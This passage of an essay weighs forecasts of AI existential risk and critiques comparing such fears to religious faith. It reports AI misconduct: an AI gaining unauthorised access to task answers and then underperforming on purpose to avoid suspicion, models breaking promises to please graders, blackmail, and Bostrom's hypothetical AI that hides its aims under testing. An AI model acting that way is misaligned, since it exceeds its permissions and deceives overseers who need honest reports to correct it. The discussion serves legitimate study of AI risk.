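Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim like the third is 40% or 50%, yet shifts of that size across the premises can change the answer by a factor of eight. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%. Adding about seven points to every premise is enough to produce that increase.

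Some readers thought the method made the risk look too small. In his review of Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?", Eli Lifland objects to asking how people might avoid a catastrophe, when the harder task is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Using six premises also makes disaster seem to require six things to go wrong. Carlsmith agreed that a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the risk.

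Carlsmith's arithmetic is still useful, unlike the decorative formula for crime that Haack mocks. Probabilities of this kind do multiply, so a reader who thinks 40% should be 10% can calculate how the final estimate changes. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and gave them because a phrase like "significant risk" conceals disagreement. That is a fair defence, since two people can both call the risk significant when one means 1% and the other 50%.

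People tend to leave out the caveats when they repeat someone else's number. A post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, lists Carlsmith's figure in a table as a plain 5%, with the premises in a footnote. The table's other estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 or later run from 0.0005% to 10%. The definitions and dates differ somewhat, but a 20,000-fold range suggests that people are reporting their prior beliefs.

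People who fear AI can also answer in Hayek's own terms that "AI could end badly" is a pattern prediction, since it specifies no date, weapon or company. Yudkowsky has often made the point with chess: he can predict that he would lose to a champion without being able to predict the champion's moves. This answers anyone who demands a detailed story before taking the danger seriously. But the chess prediction rests on a long record of games, and superintelligence has no such record. Hayek also required a pattern prediction to rule something out, and the claim that AI could end badly rules out almost nothing.

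### The forecasters' record

The most careful attempt to put numbers on these risks is a tournament that the institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so for distant questions the organisers also rewarded participants for correctly guessing what the others would forecast. People who are good at this may or may not be good at predicting the future.

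Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

Few participants changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically sifting the evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, with little risk of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. A kinder explanation is that weak evidence and very different priors can keep even perfect Bayesians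 from agreeing, but in that case the forecasts mostly reflect the priors each side started with.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the probability of extinction six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to such questions, but added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

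By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

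Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Both also underestimated progress on three other tests of AI. This is awkward for critics who assume that AI forecasters exaggerate. But underestimating what AI can do is a different error from underestimating how dangerous it is, and the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The forecasters' record so far is therefore no reason to prefer either the 3% estimate or the 0.38% one.

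### How "AI 2027" has fared

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues made a much bolder forecast, describing month by month how AI might become superhuman. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

Some of *AI 2027*'s predictions were specific enough to check. One was that AI agents would score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, the best score at the end of September 2025 was 82%. In April 2026 an independent scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Most of the rest were still emerging or too early to test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions and found that measurable progress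 was running at about 65% of the pace it had predicted. By August its estimate was 70–90%.

That August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, also shows how much the dates depend on judgement. They wanted to know when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up using AI to write code. They had been relying on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough. So they gave more weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Uplift is harder to measure, but Hayek would have approved of choosing it anyway.

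Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the required level at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. But a survey of Anthropic's staff had put uplift at 4, and a study by the evaluation group METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low. With the same doubling time, starting from 4 gives autumn 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives spring 2029.

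The dates have also moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 by April. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If so, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress.

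Forecasters who publish their inputs and change their dates when the evidence changes are doing what Bayesian updating requires, though a critic could call this instability. They have also been right about their main prediction, that AI would advance very fast. But the fact that AI reached a programming score roughly when predicted does not support the harder part of the scenario, in which AI turns on the people who built it and defeats them.

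Their clearest misses were about people. They expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and to make acquiring computing power a high priority. Apparently it had done neither. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. They suspect they picked the wrong survey, since AI seems to them far more prominent than a year earlier. Hayek would have recognised both problems. A government's decision doesn't follow a trend line, and the figure that was easiest to obtain may not have measured what mattered.

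## Whether belief in superintelligence works like religious faith

Forecasts about AI may mostly reflect people's prior beliefs, and many critics say those beliefs come from religion or from the needs that religion serves. Some of these critics mean that believers in superintelligence have no evidence. Others mean that no evidence could change the believers' minds, or that the story of superintelligence copies an older one about salvation and the end of the world.

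### Belief without evidence

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that people who expect the singularity are fideists, meaning that their belief rests on faith and not on argument or evidence. (The word came into philosophy from Catholic theology in the late nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and philosophers still dispute its use.)

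They start with events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time. The resurrection of Jesus is one example, and the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people is another. They do not call the singularity supernatural. They only say that both beliefs need grounds, and they recognise three views of what the grounds should be:

- Rationalism requires a formally valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable.
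- Empiricism requires direct perception of the being or event, perhaps with a valid argument added.
- Fideism holds that people ought to believe even with little or no evidence.

Nobody has perceived a superintelligence, so they turn to the main argument for expecting one. The mathematician I. J. Good gave it in 1965 and Chalmers refined it in 2010:

1. People will create AI at the human level.
2. That AI will create an AI above the human level.
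3. The AI above the human level will create a superintelligence.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises. Bringsjord and his co-authors grade them on a scale devised by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose upper half runs from "probable" through "beyond reasonable doubt" and "evident" to "certain". They say the first premise is neither certain nor beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. It was not evident in 2012 either, when a sharp toddler could converse better than any machine, and no machine could write the programs that teachers set for beginners. They think it is not even probable, given how little AI had achieved by then. They also complain that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence differs from human intelligence. They conclude that believers are left with only fideism,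 which is belief based on faith rather than reason.

Their evidence is now out of date, since current models converse fluently and write far harder programs. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the idea of the singularity, replied in the same volume that the programming task sounded feasible even in 2012. He also thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics.

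The classification is also faulty. If each of the three premises has a 60% chance of being true given the ones before, each is "probable", but the chance that all three are true is only about 22%. The rationalist rule would then permit belief in something unlikely. Also, a person whose premises turn out to be improbable has made a weak argument, which is different from holding that no argument is necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* noticed that Bringsjord sets out to debunk arguments for the singularity, and began to suspect that Bringsjord did not know what "fideist" means. Neither Good nor Chalmers fits the definition.

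Bringsjord and colleagues concede that part of their case against the premises "isn't much of an argument", and that the singularity may still happen. Bringsjord and Bringsjord were harsher in an abstract from the year before, which described belief in the singularity as at best "a religious view of the lowest order".

### Belief that no evidence could change

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015) that Singularitarianism, "like all views based on faith", is irrefutable, meaning that no evidence could count against it. He complained that its followers predict superintelligence at dates close enough to worry about but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong. He also objected to arguing from the mere possibility of superintelligence, since the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse are logically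 possible too.

Floridi thought the "AItheists", who insist that computers can never think and that there is nothing to discuss, belonged to a rival church and were as mistaken as the Singularitarians. In a later essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), he compared the future of AI to a dark room where people imagine monsters when they could turn on the light.

Floridi's complaint about dates doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which gave its predictions by month and whose forecasters published the ones they got wrong. He also granted that machines outperform people at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster", and the argument for alarm depends only on how well they perform those tasks.

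The legal scholar John Danaher, writing as a sympathiser, found a more precise parallel. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) begins with a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. The suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably" because, they say, people know too little about reality and morality to judge which suffering is pointless.

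Bostrom rejects a similar step. Critics had proposed testing an AI repeatedly in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI might understand it was being tested and behave well until it was too strong to stop. He calls this the "treacherous turn". In both cases, people defend a belief about a superior mind by saying that its observable conduct is a poor guide to its purposes.

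According to critics of sceptical theism, a theist who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree cannot know whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may create a similar problem. Bostrom allows that an AI might deliberately fail tests to hide its abilities, so for all anyone knows, a dangerous one already exists. In 2015, Danaher gave Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as examples of systems that might fall under this suspicion. He argues that either the suspicion is absurd and Bostrom should revise his idea, or it is justified and people should be shutting down AI research altogether.

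Good behaviour can be weak evidence that an AI is safe without being worthless. Suppose a safe AI passes every test and a treacherous one passes 80% of them. By Bayesian updating, each pass multiplies the odds that the AI is safe by 1.25, and ten independent passes multiply them by about nine. But an AI that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so the tests are not independent, and ten passes may be little better evidence than one. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a model with the wrong goals fails such tests, which researchers can investigate.

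### "More theology than science"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares of holding a view that is immune to evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents and aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. They open the paper by saying that their critics think Mechanize's work will destroy the world.

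Barnett and his co-authors criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that present training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The reviewers say that a theory about training methods should predict something about today's models, and that the book offers parables instead. They don't ask for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. When Yudkowsky and Soares explain a chatbot's friendliness as role-play, the reviewers compare them to someone who suspects a colleague of poisoning homemade cookies.

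Trusting that a colleague's cookies aren't poisoned is a poor comparison, because people have known many colleagues and seen how rarely they poison anyone. Nobody has comparable experience with superhuman machines.

Barnett and colleagues have better arguments than this. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only alter genes, which don't store what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They conclude that the results of training should be easier to predict. They also argue that AI improves gradually, so engineers should have time to find and correct faults while the machines are still weak enough to control.

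The reviewers also undermine their title by citing evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. The two had listed misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail by Claude and praise of Hitler by Grok, as signs of alien drives. The reviewers reply that this behaviour is all too human and supports the opposite conclusion. They add that people rarely catch AIs plotting murder, although the theory would lead one to expect it. If observations can count against the theory like this, it isn't unfalsifiable, however stubborn its defenders may be.

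Haack's third sign of scientism, a preoccupation with separating science from non-science, also applies to this dispute. Much good history would fail Popper's test of falsifiability. Critics who dismiss a warning about AI as "not science" use "science" as a term of praise and leave open whether the warning is true. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objected similarly that the reviewers accept only empirical evidence. But the reviewers also complain that the theory makes no predictions about existing models, which is the kind of specific criticism Haack asks for.

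### Testing why a model behaves well

Researchers have begun to test part of the warning. A model might behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or only because its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which explanation is right by watching the model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research separated what a grader rewards from what company leaders want. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and the leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these were reversed. The researchers did not put these claims in the instructions, because the model might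 have disbelieved them or recognised a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
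|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on its estimate of what the grader wanted. It also sided with the grader more often on questions of coding style, though this trend varied across evaluations. If the gap had stayed small, the experiment would have been evidence against the fear that training teaches models to please their graders.

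Seeking a high score is very different from seeking to overthrow humanity. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and only the second resembles Bostrom's treacherous AI. But Højmark and colleagues mention a closer case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This makes Danaher's worry about machines that hide their abilities seem less absurd than it did in 2015.

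AI companies now have to argue in detail that their models are not hiding anything. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is very unlikely in its models, and lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

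METR's reassurance came mainly from the limits of what the models could do, and less from Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It will therefore weaken as the models improve, unless the evidence about their goals gets better.

### Salvation, apocalypse and TESCREAL

Other critics focus less on evidence than on where the ideas came from. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci attributes the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent and that people will upload their minds to the influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. He notes that other approaches are common in Japan. Geraci and Robinson find the structure of texts such as the Book of Revelation in the predictions of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

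In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, makes a related argument about transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology through technology. In her view, it takes over religious hopes, such as the defeat of death, and looks to technology for salvation. Kurzweil's writing lends itself to this comparison. Proudfoot notes that he has written that a universe saturated with intelligence would "wake up", and that this is about as close to God as he can imagine.

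The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres cast a much wider net in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s
- Singularitarianism
- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through space
- rationalism, in LessWrong's sense
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good
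- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, that they have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that their promise of utopia drives the race to build general AI. They also argue, without relying on this history, that engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose but cannot adequately test the safety of one meant to do everything.

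In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker describes a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, promises to transcend all limits, including death, and is profitable. This description fits Kurzweil and the would-be builders of space colonies well, but not people who want to halt the development of AI, a highly profitable technology.

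*The TESCREAL Bungle* (2024), Ozy Brennan's reply to Gebru and Torres, objects to treating people with very different goals as one movement. The label covers people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, people who want governments to forbid it, and effective altruists whose main concern is malaria or farm animals. Some people belong to more than one of these groups, but that doesn't mean the groups share a creed.

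Even a proven religious origin would not make the beliefs false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny initial state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the matter through observation. A resemblance to religion doesn't prove a religious origin either, since a warning about any sufficiently powerful technology will involve great promise, great danger and people who say they saw it coming. The resemblance does show that the story might attract people whether or not it is true, so its popularity is poor evidence for it.

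### The record of failed apocalypses

The comparison with religion works better as an argument from the record of failed predictions. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and it has not ended. Followers of the American preacher William Miller waited in vain for the return of Christ on 22 October 1844. Secular predictions of catastrophe have failed too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. This record raises the question of why the prediction about AI should be any different.

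As a rough calculation of how much this record should count, suppose 200 such predictions have been made and all of them failed. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the next one's chance of success as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of past predictions plus two. That gives 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, which is close to the median superforecaster's 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI. Raising the estimate from 0.5% to the AI experts' 3% requires evidence about six times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Reaching 10% requires evidence about 22 times as likely, and reaching 99% about 20,000 times.

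The failure rate of past doomsday predictions is a shaky starting figure. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so people would only ever see such predictions fail, however dangerous the world was. This doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes, which leave survivors to record them. The figure also depends on which predictions are counted, because scientists' warnings about particular technologies have a better record than prophecies. Some predicted disasters didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases would damage the ozone layer, and governments later banned those gases.

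A commenter on *The AI Messiah*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about how belief in superintelligence resembles religion, accepts the case for AI risk despite the low base rate. The commenter says most people have heard so many convincing arguments turn out to be wrong that being convinced is hardly evidence of anything. That caution is usually healthy, but too much of it would stop people from ever trusting their own reasoning.

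The base rate should therefore count heavily for someone who has merely found the argument persuasive, and less for someone who has examined the evidence. Miller relied on calculations from the Book of Daniel, whereas people who worry about AI can point to machines that exist, improve every few months and sometimes deceive the people testing them. A factor of six or even 22 seems reasonable for such evidence, but not a factor of 20,000. The record of failed apocalypses is therefore a much better argument against Yudkowsky's near-certainty than against taking the danger seriously.
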